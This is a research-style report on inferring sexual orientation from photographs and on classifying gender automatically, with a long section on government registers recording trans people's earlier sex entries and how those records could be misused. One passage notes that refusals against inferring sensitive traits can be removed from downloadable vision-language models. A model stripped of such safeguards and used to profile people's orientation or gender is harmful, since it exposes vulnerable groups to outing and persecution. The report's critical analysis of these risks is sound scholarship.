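The next test covered the middle of each picture with a growing black rectangle. With half of the picture covered, hardly any of the face remained, but the classifier still did better than chance. It did so even when only a thin border, 3.3% of the picture, was left. The scores fell as the rectangle grew, so the face contributed something, but the original method evidently also detects something in the background.

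Brightness seems to be one of the clues. Gay men's photographs were brighter than straight men's, and lesbians' were darker than straight women's. Dawei Wang found the same pattern in the background as in the face, so the lighter skin of the average gay man in the original study may have come from lighting, filters or the choice of photograph. Orientation accounted for less than 1% of the variation in brightness. The dissertation misleadingly describes some of the results from blurred and covered photographs as "huge effect sizes". Women's photographs shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels gave an AUC of 0.62, which means the classifier got 38 of every 100 pairs wrong.

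| AUC | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Leuner, one photograph | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Leuner, three photographs | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Leuner, face shape only, one photograph | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Leuner, 25 coloured squares, one photograph | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Dawei Wang, average score across each person's photographs | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Dawei Wang, five photographs | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Dawei Wang, 12 features of self-presentation | 0.55 | 0.61 |

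Kosinski and Wang had argued that VGG-Face should ignore such things, because its makers trained it to recognise the same person in different pictures. But a habit, such as always wearing glasses, can also help to identify a person. Dawei Wang gives the example of an extrovert who posts pictures taken outdoors and an introvert who posts one taken in her bedroom. The light is then a fairly reliable way to tell the two women apart, even though it has nothing to do with the shape of their faces.

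To find out how much facial structure matters, researchers would need to photograph everyone with the same camera, lighting, pose and expression, and without glasses or make-up. Dawei Wang recommends this and concludes that dating photographs cannot answer the question. The answer would matter to a police force that had only passport photographs, in which people don't choose the background or angle. A classifier that had learned from smiles, baseball caps and lighting might be nearly useless on them.

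### A disputed reanalysis

In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* (December 2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman published an anonymous psychologist's complaint about the original data. According to Gelman, the psychologist's collaborator shuffled the data five million times and each time applied Wang and Kosinski's procedure for trimming the sample. The procedure always left between 3,994 and 4,110 gay men and between 3,760 and 3,846 lesbians, whereas Wang and Kosinski reported 3,947 and 3,441. The collaborator then refitted the classifier on a shuffled version of the data and got AUCs below 0.57.

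The counts suggest that Wang and Kosinski did not assemble the sample exactly as the paper describes, and Gelman thinks so too. The low AUCs are harder to interpret. Wang and Kosinski had removed some variables from the public files and added a little random noise to protect people's identities, though they expected this to have a minimal effect. The reanalysis may also contain an error. For example, if the shuffling separated the faces from their labels, the AUC would drop to about 0.5 whatever the faces contained. Gelman had not run the code. Both replications used new photographs and got much better results than 0.57, so these classifiers do seem to beat chance on dating photographs. The original figure of 0.81 for men is less certain, since neither replication came close to it with one photograph.

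### The argument about hormones

Wang and Kosinski connected their results to the prenatal hormone theory. According to this theory, gay men were exposed to less of certain hormones in the womb than straight men, and lesbians to more than straight women. The same hormones affect the face, so gay men should have slightly more feminine faces and lesbians slightly more masculine ones. The average faces seemed to fit this prediction.

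The researchers did not measure anyone's hormones. The Conversation's *Gay-identifying AI tells us more about stereotypes than the origins of sexuality* quotes them as saying that their results gave "strong support" to the theory. Their later *Author Note* is more careful, saying that results consistent with a theory do not prove it and that they did not design the study to investigate the origins of sexual orientation.

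But the same note uses the theory to defend the classifier. It answers the objection that the program might have picked up on something other than faces by listing several checks, ending, "perhaps most importantly", with the agreement between the results and the hormone theory. That is circular unless there is separate evidence for the theory's predictions about faces, and the evidence is mixed. Malvina Skorska and colleagues, who measured photographs of 390 white men and women for a 2015 study, found that gay men had shorter noses on average than straight men, whereas Wang and Kosinski found that they had longer ones. The outline of the face was one of the best predictors in the original study but among the worst in Leuner's, where the eyes did best. Leuner's sample was younger and more varied, so the two studies are not strictly comparable, but a biological trait as general as the theory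 describes ought to show up more consistently.

Lesbians in the original study also wore baseball caps more often, used less eye make-up and smiled less than straight women. Few people would attribute wearing a baseball cap to prenatal hormones. Kosinski and Wang reply that these traits are gender-atypical too, and that the prenatal hormone theory predicts gender-atypical preferences as well as facial features. Because the theory can explain both jaw shape and choice of hat, it is difficult to test with photographs.

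The dispute bears on whether the study revived physiognomy, the claim that character can be read from the face. The *Author Note* rejects the old physiognomists' methods and racism but says modern science supports their main claim, that the face displays character to some extent. If much of the signal comes from glasses, lighting and the choice of picture, the study supports a more ordinary claim, that people's photographs reflect how they live and whom they hope to attract. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) object in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* that studies like this one strip a social phenomenon of its context for the sake of scientific precision. On a dating site, people may want potential partners to recognise them as gay.

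### What happens outside a balanced sample

About half of the people in the original study and the replications were gay, compared with only 5% in the earlier example of a town of 10,000 people. In that town, a classifier with 80% sensitivity (the share of gay people it flags) and 80% specificity (the share of straight people it doesn't flag) would flag 400 gay people and 1,900 straight people, so only about 17% of the people it flagged would be gay.

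The classifier would be right about 8,000 of the 10,000 people, whereas a program that labelled everyone straight would be right about 9,500.

These figures are fair to the technology. On the bell-curve assumption, 80% sensitivity and specificity correspond to an AUC of about 0.88, the value Wang and Kosinski reported for men with three photographs each. With one photograph each, the list would be less accurate.

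People make the same mistake without software. Leuner describes a 2010 study by Christopher Olivola and Todorov in which people assumed that 90% of the population was straight but guessed "straight" for only about 60% of the photographs.

Kosinski and Wang accept the arithmetic but point out that a user can choose a stricter threshold. They describe 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, each with five photographs. The 100 men with the highest scores included 47 gay men, the top 30 included 23, and the top 10 included nine.

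This is a fair answer to anyone who says that the base rate makes the software harmless. But it depends on the classifier working as well on the government's photographs as it did on the dating site's, and a mismatch between the two can do the most damage at the top of the list. If a program has learned to treat bright pictures as a sign of gay men, and one passport office uses brighter lamps than the others, people photographed there could fill the first few pages of the list.

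Even the list that is 17% gay would be useful to police who are willing to search 2,300 phones. Its share of gay people is more than three times the population's, so police could use it to decide whose phones to search first. They would then also search the phones of the 1,900 straight people on it.

### The authors' defence of publication

GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, two American LGBTQ groups, condemned the study when it appeared. GLAAD's chief digital officer, Jim Halloran, said that "technology cannot identify someone's sexual orientation". Todorov worried that merely discussing such methods might encourage repressive governments to try them, even if they did not work.

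Kosinski and Wang say in the *Author Note* that they found the results disturbing and spent a long time deciding whether to publish. They argue that they built no new tool but used a free face-recognition network, public photographs and a textbook method, as anyone with ordinary skills could have done. In their view, companies and governments already knew this, but the people at risk did not. Kosinski also withheld the name of the dating site to discourage copycats. *Amateurs, dilettantes, hacks, cowboys, clones* (2017), a post on Gelman's blog, calls this probably the biggest fault in the paper, because other researchers need to know where data came from.

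The claim that the method was easy is convincing, since a master's student repeated it within about a year. The claim that others were already using it is weaker. The note cites patents, an article about surveillance in China and another about Faception, a company that said it could spot terrorists and gifted poker players by their faces. These sources show that people wanted to sell or buy software that reads character from faces, but not that anybody was using it to find gay people. Greggor Mattson, the sociologist who wrote the 2018 critique with Gelman and Simpson, commented on Gelman's post that queer artists and digital rights groups had already been studying the dangers of face recognition, and called it patronising for outsiders to announce them.

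A warning is most useful when somebody can act on it. According to the *Author Note*, Facebook stopped making likes publicly visible by default within weeks of Kosinski's 2013 paper. People can't hide their faces with a similar setting, and Dawei Wang found that blurring or covering a face does not fully remove the signal. *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (Wang 2022), the journal version of that work, concludes that companies and governments should be responsible for protecting people. Kosinski and Wang doubt that any law can guarantee privacy, and think gay people's safety will depend on tolerance and human rights. That is probably right in the long run, but it offers little help to someone in a country that has just made homosexuality a crime.

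Privacy International's *Questions continue about study claiming that AI can infer sexual orientation* reports that Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell attributed the privacy danger less to AI than to mass surveillance. Leuner, however, thinks automation matters even if machines guess no better than people. A bigoted official can look at perhaps a few hundred photographs in a day, while software can go through a national identity database, applying the same prejudice to every face in it.

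Trying to infer sexual orientation from a photograph has also become technically easier since 2017. Wang and Kosinski needed thousands of labelled photographs, but a user can now ask a vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, about a photograph. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it had trained GPT-4 with vision to refuse most requests to infer sensitive traits. People can remove such refusals from models whose weights they can download. These models' answers would not necessarily be accurate. The language models that described most invented people as LGBTQ from a name alone could write a confident profile of each one, and a user who saw only one profile could not tell that the models described most people this way.

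### The EU's ban

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that categorise people using their biometric data to "deduce or infer" their sex life or sexual orientation. The ban also covers race, political opinions, trade union membership and religious or philosophical beliefs. It applies to companies that sell such systems and organisations that use them. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a system that analyses photographs on a social media platform, guesses which users are gay and shows them advertisements on that basis.

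A company cannot escape the ban by showing that its guesses are poor, since the Act does not set a minimum accuracy.

The ban has several limits:

- It covers systems that categorise people individually. A program that estimated only the share of gay people in a crowd might fall outside it.
- It does not cover labelling or filtering biometric datasets that somebody acquired lawfully. A developer might label faces by ethnicity, for example, to check that a program works equally well for everyone.
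- The same exception mentions "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The Act's introduction gives sorting pictures by hair or eye colour as an example, which suggests a narrow meaning, but a police force could argue for a wider one.
- The Act does not apply to systems that people develop and use solely for scientific research, or to those used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

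The Act would probably not have stopped Wang and Kosinski, because it exempts research, though data protection law would still have restricted what they could do with the photographs. The national security exemption is more worrying, because Washington and Ottawa carried out their purges in the name of national security.

Dawei Wang's experiments also expose a gap in the definition. Biometric data comes from a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. The numbers VGG-Face produces from a face clearly qualify, but the brightness of a bedroom wall and a thin border around a photograph with the face blacked out do not. A company that guessed users' orientation from the last two alone could argue that it was not using biometrics. It would still have to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation, whose rules on sensitive data also cover such guesses.

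## Government records of trans people's sex and name

A population register can identify a trans person from details the state already holds, whereas a program that classifies faces has to guess. If an entry for "Sabine Müller, female" also includes "formerly Thomas, male", any clerk who opens it can tell that Sabine is probably trans. The state may have kept the earlier details for a routine reason, such as finding her pension contributions.

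A register like this misses trans people who have never changed their documents. Unless it records why an entry changed, it can also wrongly suggest that someone is trans when the change only corrected a clerk's mistake.

### Berlin's transvestite passes

Before 1933, German police could arrest people for "gross mischief" if their clothes did not match their recorded sex, although no law specifically banned cross-dressing. From about 1909, Berlin police gave some of these people a certificate that became known as a transvestite pass. Applicants usually needed a medical report, often from Magnus Hirschfeld or a colleague. Any officer who stopped the holder could see from the pass that the police already knew that the holder wore men's or women's clothes.

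The pass could protect its holder from arrest, but applicants had to give the police their legal name and a doctor's account of their private life. People who never applied ran a higher risk of arrest but left no such record with the police.

The Nazis' treatment of pass holders varied. Police withdrew the pass of Gerd Kubbe, who had been registered as female at birth, and held him in the Lichtenburg concentration camp for much of 1938. They then released him and let him wear men's clothes again. Historians have not shown that the Nazis worked through the pass files systematically, as they did with lists of homosexual men.

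### British pension records

Britain's pension records had to include each person's sex because men and women paid different contributions and retired at different ages, men at 65 and women at 60. In *Hacking the Cis-tem* (2019), the historian Mar Hicks describes how trans people asked the pensions ministry to correct their records in the 1950s and 1960s, as the ministry was moving them onto computers. Officials had earlier agreed to some of these requests, but Hicks argues that they became less willing as the records were computerised, and that they deliberately designed the new system not to accommodate trans people. Hicks calls this one of the earliest examples of transphobic algorithmic bias.

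The pension rules were also a cause, because they treated men and women differently. Even without the computer, officials would have had to decide which rules applied to a trans woman. But clerks could no longer make an exception for one person, as they could with a paper card, because the program applied the same decision to everyone until somebody paid to rewrite it.

Christine Goodwin, a trans woman, later told the European Court of Human Rights how the records affected her. The benefits department had marked her file "sensitive" so that only staff of a certain grade could open it, which meant she needed a special appointment even for trivial matters. The department still sent her letters in her old name and refused to give her a new national insurance number. When she started a job in 1996, she had to give her employer the old number, and she believed the employer used it to trace her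 earlier identity. Colleagues stopped speaking to her. In 2002 the court ruled that Britain had violated her right to private life.

### Germany's new data fields

Since November 2024, people in Germany have been able to change their sex entry and first names by making a declaration at a registry office. The Self-Determination Act, which allows this, replaced a 1981 law that required expert reports. The Act generally forbids revealing a person's earlier name or sex entry, with exceptions for official registers.

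An earlier version of the bill would have sent the old and new details of everyone who changed them to security agencies, including the federal police and two of the three intelligence services. According to Context's *Is Germany's trans self-ID bill a threat to data privacy?*, the agencies would have had to delete the details of anyone not already in their records. A spokeswoman for the federal data protection commissioner said the government had not explained why the agencies needed to know a person's gender. Parliament dropped the clause before passing the Act.

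The dispute then moved to the population register, in which everyone living in Germany must be listed. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments, asked the federal government to let offices pass on earlier sex entries. Since 1 April 2025 the register has stored the earlier sex entry (field 0702), the date of the change (0703), and the authority that made the change, along with its file number (0704).

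In September 2025 Germany's interior ministry (Bundesministerium des Innern) sent the Bundesrat a regulation that would let registration offices share these fields from 1 November 2026. The *Verordnung zur Umsetzung des Gesetzes über die Selbstbestimmung* (2025), Bundesrat paper 419/25, lists who would receive them.

| Recipient | Fields | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Registration office in a person's new town | 0702–0704, plus notes on earlier first names (0304, 0305) | To keep the register correct and observe the disclosure ban |
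| Pension insurance data office | 0702–0704 | To tell declarations under the Act from corrected mistakes |
| Federal Central Tax Office | 0702 | To protect these people's data in the tax number system |
| Authorities looking up a named person | 0702–0704 | To recognise that someone has changed their entry |

The form that the registration office fills in when somebody moves house would also show their earlier first name and sex. If a woman changed her entry at 20 and moved house at 50, a clerk she has never met could read "Thomas, male" on her form.

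### The case for the regulation and against it

The German government (Bundesregierung) explained its reasons in *Speicherung und Weitergabe von persönlichen Daten* (2025), a reply to questions from Green members of parliament. German authorities have no general personal number, so they match records by name, date of birth, address and sex. If a register lists someone as Thomas Müller, male, a search for Sabine Müller, female, will not find them. The old law protected trans people's earlier data very strictly. The government said this was possible only because few people got through the law's demanding procedure.

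The government also said it treated these changes like any other change of name. This is true of the name fields, because the register also keeps a married person's earlier surname. But the new sex fields exist for people who use the Act, and a maiden name exposes people to little hostility. People cannot object to the processing of their old details, though the government said the rules would not apply retroactively.

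According to the Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2025), the interior and legal committees recommended approval, but the family committee recommended rejection. The family committee pointed out that registration offices had handled changed sex entries for decades without these transfers. It also said that many public bodies can retrieve register data automatically, so people would lose track of who knew about their changed entry.

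The family committee asked why authorities could not use the tax number, which the state gives each person only once. Bundesverband Trans* (2025), a national trans association, also wanted the ministry to examine alternatives. When the Green members asked whether it had, the government said officials had closely examined the need for the transfers, but did not explain why the tax number would not work. Parliament had already decided in 2021 to introduce that number as a common identifier in about 50 registers, so the government's main reason should weaken as authorities connect those registers.

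A common number has drawbacks too, because it makes it easier to combine all the state's records on a person. Goodwin's employer may have traced her through her number. But a clerk can't tell a person's sex from the number alone, and only somebody who already has the old record can use the number to connect the person to an old name.

The ministry also argued that offices need the earlier entry to obey the ban on disclosing it. The associations called this a paradox in the Bundesverband Trans*'s *Keine lebenslangen Zwangsoutings!* (2026). The ministry has a point, since a clerk who doesn't know that a name is protected might read it aloud. But a general warning could prevent that without revealing the reason, if it also covered other groups, such as adoptees and people hiding from violent partners.

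Authorities could also search by an old entry without that entry being shown to everyone. An authority that has only "Thomas Müller, male" on file could search with those details and receive Sabine's current record. That authority would learn about the change, but one that already knew her as Sabine would not. The draft allows searches by the earlier entry, but it also lets authorities retrieve that entry with the rest of the record.

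The Bundesrat was due to vote on 17 October 2025, but the item was taken off the agenda, which stopped the planned transfers at least for the time being. Talks between the ministries and five associations that December did not settle the dispute. On 25 March 2026 the interior ministry wrote that there was still no decision and that it was still seeking agreement on the regulation. In the same letter, Bundesregierung (2026), it confirmed that the register has been storing the earlier entries since April 2025. Taking the item off the agenda did not delete those entries.

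### Baden-Württemberg's police

The states make their own rules for sending register data to their own police. LSVD⁺ (2025), a queer rights association, asked Bavaria's interior ministry whether the state criminal police could sort the data by the reason it was sent. Bavaria's rules already provided for sending current and earlier sex entries at the time.

In November 2025 Baden-Württemberg's interior ministry adopted a similar rule, to take effect a year later. Registration offices would automatically send earlier first names and sex entries to the local police and the state criminal police. The ministry defended the rule in January 2026, in reply to a question from Wahl, an opposition member of the state parliament (Wahl 2026, *Änderung der Meldeverordnung*). It said that without the update, police might no longer be able to match a person to older information. Police use this information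 to prosecute people, assess threats and check whether somebody is reliable. The ministry particularly mentioned extremism and terrorism.

Before adopting the rule, the ministry consulted local authorities, churches, a broadcaster and school councils, but no queer organisation. Queeres Netzwerk Baden-Württemberg's *Kein Zwangsouting* (2026), a petition published on 6 October, objected that police could already obtain the data when they suspected somebody. This answers only part of the ministry's argument, because police looking for Thomas Müller may not know whose data to request if they do not know that Thomas is now called Sabine. But the ministry could have met that need by sending police only the changes that matched people they already had on file.

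On 30 October, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the new interior minister, Manuel Hagel, changed the plan. According to the Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Hagel ändert Kurs bei Meldedaten von Transgender-Personen* (2026), registration offices will no longer send changes of sex entry to the police. They will still send everyone's name changes, including those of people who marry or divorce. Hagel said that police keep and update the data only if they already have a record of the person, that they delete most of it immediately, and that the ministry will write this into the regulation.

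The change helps people who alter only their sex entry or choose a neutral name such as Kim. It helps much less when someone changes their name from Thomas to Sabine, because the two first names reveal almost as much as the sex entry did. Newly married people usually change only their surname, so filtering the messages for changed first names could still identify many of the trans people. Prompt deletion therefore matters more than removing the sex field, and somebody outside the police would have to check that it happens. Hagel's decision also left the federal fields in place, and the Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Transgender-Demo in Ulm* (2026) reported that campaigners in Ulm still wanted a change to the national registration law.

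### Are these records like the pink lists?

Mission TRANS*, a support group in Stuttgart, compared the plan with the pink lists in an open letter to Cem Özdemir, who had just won the state election. Dozens of other organisations signed it. The letter cites the lists as proof that governments can misuse personal data to persecute minorities. It also mentions recent restrictions on trans people's rights in the United States.

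This comparison, like Volker Beck's between the 2005 police keyword and the pink lists, is more useful as a warning than as a description. People have a legal right to change their sex entry, so police have no offence to investigate. Baden-Württemberg also meant to update existing police records, not to open one on every trans person.

The warning applies mainly to the national register. Its new fields are more accurate than the pink lists were, because people declared the information themselves and the file number shows that the change was not a correction.

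The draft federal regulation forbids searches that would list only people who have changed their sex entry. The ministry added this protection while consulting on the text, and it would stop an ordinary official from compiling such a list out of curiosity. But a later government could quickly repeal the rule, and the data needed for the list would already be sorted.

Someone could compile such a list even without the new fields, because the register also keeps earlier first names. A program could look for people who changed from a typically male name to a typically female one, or the reverse. It would miss some people and wrongly include others, and somebody would have to decide to build it, whereas the new fields remove most of that work.

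### Lists and medical records in the United States

Recording the reason for a change of sex can make trans people easier to identify. In June 2022, the office of Texas attorney general Ken Paxton asked the state's Department of Public Safety who had changed their sex on a driving licence in the previous two years. The Washington Post reported that the department found more than 16,000 changes but could not separate trans people from people correcting a mistake without checking the records by hand. It gave Paxton's office no list. In Germany, officials could use field 0704 to make that distinction without a manual check.

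In August 2024 the Texas Department of Public Safety stopped accepting court orders as grounds for changing the sex on a driver's licence. It told staff to email each request to an internal address with the subject line "Sex Change Court Order". The Texas Newsroom later reported that the department had gathered more than 100 names from these refused requests in about a year, without publicly explaining why it wanted them.

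In February 2026 Kansas cancelled the driver's licences of about 1,700 people who had changed the sex shown on them with the state's approval, and wrote to tell them. It could do this quickly because its licence records showed who they were. Two residents challenged the law behind the cancellations in a state court.

The federal government has sought medical records. In July 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had sent more than 20 subpoenas to doctors and clinics that treated transgender minors. It said it was investigating fraud and the improper promotion of drugs. Some subpoenas asked for patients' names, dates of birth, addresses and social security numbers. The department lost several of the early disputes over the subpoenas.

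| Hospital | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Children's Hospital | September 2025 | A judge cancelled the subpoena and found that its purpose was improper |
| Children's Hospital of Philadelphia | November 2025 | A judge struck out the demands that would have identified patients |
| Children's Hospital Los Angeles | January 2026 | The department dropped its demand for identifying details in a settlement |

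The Los Angeles settlement suggests that the department did not need the names for at least part of its investigation. To find out whether a clinic used false billing codes, an investigator has to see the codes and the treatments but usually does not need the patients' addresses.

The government has had more success with passports. In January 2025 President Trump ordered that they show the holder's sex at birth. A lower court blocked the policy, but in November 2025 the Supreme Court let it take effect while the case continued. The majority said the government was only attesting to a historical fact, as it does when it shows a person's country of birth. But a border guard in a hostile country can learn from such a passport that a woman is trans, which can put her in danger.

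### The EU Court of Justice's rulings on gender data

Two rulings in 2025 limit what organisations in the EU may record about gender. The first concerned SNCF Connect, which sells French railway tickets online and made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". After a complaint from Mousse, an association that fights discrimination against LGBTQ people, the EU's Court of Justice held in January 2025 that the company did not need a customer's title to sell a ticket and could greet everyone with a neutral phrase. The company had mentioned night trains with carriages reserved for women, but the Court said this could not justify asking every customer.

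The second, in March 2025, concerned an Iranian trans man known as VP. Hungary gave him refugee status in 2014 because he was trans, then registered him as female. When he asked for a correction, the authorities refused because he had not provided proof of surgery. The Court ruled that data protection law entitles people to have inaccurate gender data corrected. An authority may ask for reasonable evidence but may not require surgery.

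VP's case would be of little help to a German who wanted field 0702 deleted, because "Earlier entry: male" accurately records what the register used to contain and so needs no correction. The railway case looks more useful. A public authority relies on different legal grounds from a company selling tickets, but both must limit themselves to the data they need, and the Court asked whether the company could have managed with less. The "Alternatives" section of the German draft contains only the word "None", and a court would probably ask why the tax number was not enough.

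## Automatic gender recognition

Automatic gender recognition is software for guessing a person's gender from their face, voice, walk or similar data, usually without anyone asking them. A population register, by contrast, stores a sex that the person declared or an official wrote down. Researchers have worked on automatic gender recognition since about 1990, and its main uses have been advertising, customer statistics and security.

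### From labelled pictures to "male" or "female"

Developers train gender recognition systems on thousands of pictures of faces, each labeled with a gender. Some labels come from official records or from the people in the pictures, but others come from workers who look at each face and guess. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues argue in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (2020) that the makers of face databases rarely examine such labels critically, and that this makes the databases less trustworthy.

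Automatic gender recognition otherwise works much like the classifier Wang and Kosinski built for sexual orientation. With two labels, the program needs only one score. If it gives a face 0.73 for "female", the score for "male" is 0.27, and the program outputs "female". The score can indicate uncertainty between the two labels, but not that neither applies.

The labels also determine which mistakes a test can find, because a test counts a mistake only when the program's answer differs from the label. If a worker has labelled a trans woman "male", the test counts "male" as correct and "female" as a mistake. NIST, the US government's standards agency, tested gender classifiers from five companies and a university on nearly a million visa photographs and police mugshots. The labels probably came from the same government files as the photographs. If so, the test measured how well the programs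 agreed with those files, and it would have counted a trans man who had not changed his documents as a woman.

Even with accurate labels, a program can be wrong about much of a small group and still have a high average accuracy. About 1.6% of American adults are trans or non-binary, according to a 2022 Pew survey. A program that was right about 98% of other people, but only half of trans and non-binary people, would still be right about 97% of the population.

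### Gait measured by phones

Some programs predict gender from the way people walk. Earlier ones used silhouettes from video, and later ones use the motion sensors in a phone. *Deep Learning-Based Gait Recognition Using Smartphones in the Wild* (2018), which is about identifying individuals rather than predicting gender, explains how these sensors work. The accelerometer measures acceleration in three directions, and the gyroscope measures how fast the phone is turning. A program first separates walking from the rest of the recording. To predict gender, a developer then trains a classifier on walks labelled "male" or "female", so a test misses the same kinds of errors as a test on faces.

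The sensors record the phone's movement, which depends partly on where its owner keeps it. Ovalle, Liang and Boyd (2023) point out in *Should they?* that some people carry their phone in a purse or a bra because their clothes have no pockets. If most of the women in the training data kept their phones in handbags and most of the men in trouser pockets, the classifier might learn only to distinguish handbags from pockets. Shoes and the ground also affect how a person walks. One research team controlled for clothing by recording people in a fixed set of clothes, but results from such recordings may not hold for people in the street.

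Gait data is easy to collect, even if guesses of gender based on it are poor. Android apps can generally read a phone's motion sensors without asking the user, and Ovalle and colleagues note that Texas's privacy law does not include gait in its definition of biometric data.

### How researchers defined gender

In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) examined 58 papers on gender recognition published between 1995 and 2017 in leading computer-vision journals and conferences. Based on the percentages Keyes reports, 55 of the papers assumed that there are only two genders, 42 that a person's gender cannot change, and 35 that it is visible in the body.

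The first figure is the most reliable, because a paper can usually be classified from its list of labels. The second depends more on interpretation. Keyes counted one paper because it grouped gender with age and race as "biological traits", which is weak evidence of a belief that gender can't change. A clearer example is a team that wrote of a picture tagged "female" in its data, "we suspect it is a man in a wig!", apparently without considering that the person might be trans.

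Keyes also read 12 papers that used the software to study people, mostly on social media, and none mentioned trans people. One team had checked the software against Twitter profiles. It classified as female 82% of the 2,433 users who described themselves with words such as "wife" or "mom", and as male 86% of the 2,033 who used words such as "husband" or "dad". Its label therefore differed from the gender that about one in six users had stated fairly plainly.

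Some of the papers proposed using the software to control access to toilets and changing rooms, alerting an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender walked in. Keyes feared that the operator would demand identity documents or call the police, as already happens to trans people without the software.

### The 2019 audit

In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) tested four commercial gender classification services on pictures of people who had stated their own gender. They collected 2,450 clear photographs of single faces from Instagram, 350 for each of seven hashtags: #man, #woman, #transman, #transwoman, #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender. They counted a service's answer as correct if it matched the hashtag.

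| Correct answers | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 100% | 98.3% |
| #man | 95.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 90.6% | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% |
| #transman | 61.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| #nonbinary, #genderqueer, #agender | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The services scored zero for these groups because their design gave them no way to return a correct answer. On average, they were right about 88% of the time across the first four hashtags, but about 51% of the time across all seven. A researcher who had collected only pictures of men and women would have reported the higher figure and could not have noticed the difference.

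The sample's groups overlap, because trans men also post under #man. People who use #transman may be early in transition, or may look different from trans men who do not mention being trans online. The published results count only 100 pictures of women for Microsoft, against 350 for the other services, so its perfect score may rest on fewer pictures. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain the gap of 27 percentage points between #man and #transman.

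The audit also found that a gender label could hide how uncertain the classification was. Clarifai scored a picture of a young woman beside a statue 0.500002 for one gender and 0.49997 for the other. A customer's program that used only the higher-scoring label would have treated this as a definite answer. Some services, including Microsoft's, gave customers no score.

Suppose the software monitors a changing room that 10,000 women use in a month, 50 of them trans, and makes mistakes at the average rates in the audit. It would raise an alarm about roughly 170 women who are not trans and six who are. A trans woman would be about seven times as likely as another woman to set off the alarm, but nearly all the women the operator stopped would not be trans.

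Several companies later withdrew the feature. Google, which had no gender classifier, removed labels such as "man" and "woman" from its image-labelling service in February 2020. IBM stopped offering general-purpose face analysis that June. Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would retire its gender classifier, and gave existing customers a year to stop using it. Amazon kept its classifier but advised customers against using it for decisions that affect a person's rights, privacy or access to services. In the audit, IBM's and Microsoft's classifiers had made the fewest mistakes about trans people, and Amazon's had made the most.

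The percentages therefore describe 2019 products, two of which no longer exist. Newer software may well misgender fewer trans men, but any program with only two gender labels would still score zero on the last three hashtags. Whether a company offers a gender classifier also matters less now, because a developer can ask a general vision-language model to describe the person in a picture. Such a model can write "non-binary", but its answer would still be a guess based on appearance.

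### What trans people told interviewers

*Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham, 2018) reports on telephone interviews with 13 trans people, three of whom worked in technology. All 13 had serious concerns about gender recognition, and none could think of a benefit it would bring them. They disagreed about whether being misgendered by a machine would hurt more than being misgendered by a person. Seven thought it would be worse, partly because people can be corrected and a computer seems objective. Three thought it would be easier to bear, and one of them said she would just think, "Oh, this machine is stupid." The other three expected it to feel the same.

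Four participants connected the software with earlier surveillance of queer people or other minorities. One woman feared that the American government could combine the software with a register to keep trans people out of public jobs, much as officials had used arrest records against gay employees in the 1950s.

The interviewers recruited 13 people through Facebook groups, personal contacts and trans community centres. None of them had knowingly been classified by such a system, so the interviewers asked them to imagine situations. The interviews are good evidence of what these people feared, but not of how often the harm occurs.

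### The YouTube transition videos

In the early 2010s, one of Karl Ricanek's students showed him a YouTube video of a person's face changing over months of hormone treatment. Trans people often post such videos to show others what to expect. Ricanek, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, thought face recognition would fail to match the early pictures with the later ones. His team gathered videos of 38 people to use as a test.

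Ricanek's research aimed to identify people rather than classify their gender. He told The Verge (*Transgender YouTubers had their videos grabbed to train facial recognition software*, 2017) that he wanted to know whether a terrorist could take hormones to get past face recognition at a border. Few terrorists would do this, because it takes months and permanently changes the body. A better argument for the research was that a trans traveller with an old passport photograph might have less trouble if the software still recognised her. But the same software could also out her by matching her present face with an old photograph under her former name.

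Ricanek's account of how the team handled the videos turned out to be unreliable. For *Feeling fixes*, Keyes and Austin obtained about 90 of the team's emails through a public records request and used them to check what the team had told journalists and the people in the videos.

| The team's account | What Keyes and Austin found |
|---|---|
| It had tried to ask people's permission "as a courtesy" | No record that it contacted anyone beforehand |
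| The videos carried a licence that allowed reuse | Every video they could identify had YouTube's standard licence, which did not |
| The team shared only links to the videos | An online folder held the full videos |
| It stopped sharing in 2014 | Other researchers were still getting access in 2017 |

In 2015 a member of the team wrote to another researcher that they had compiled the videos without the subjects' "written concern", presumably meaning "consent". Ricanek approved releasing pictures that year even after the colleague warned him that 13 of the videos had gone offline. The university's ethics board had never reviewed the project, because the university did not think it needed a review.

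Accounts of the dataset's size differ a hundredfold. The team's web page gave an average of 278 images per person, or about 10,600 in total, while Keyes and Austin report more than a million. Both may be right if the larger figure counts every frame of video, since a million frames is only about 15 minutes of footage per person.

The team approved all 16 requests for the data, from 15 institutions in seven countries, and some recipients passed it on to students or colleagues. The folder was still online without a password in April 2021. In VentureBeat's *How a flawed biometrics research project singled out LGBTQ+ individuals* (2022), Ricanek said that he had not known about it, that strangers would have had trouble finding it, and that he had it taken down as soon as Keyes and Austin contacted him. The emails show that he had been copied in on messages about it. He also said that the team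 had used the videos only to test existing software, because 38 people are far too few to train a face recognition system. He is right about the number, but whether the videos were used for testing or training made little difference to the people in them.

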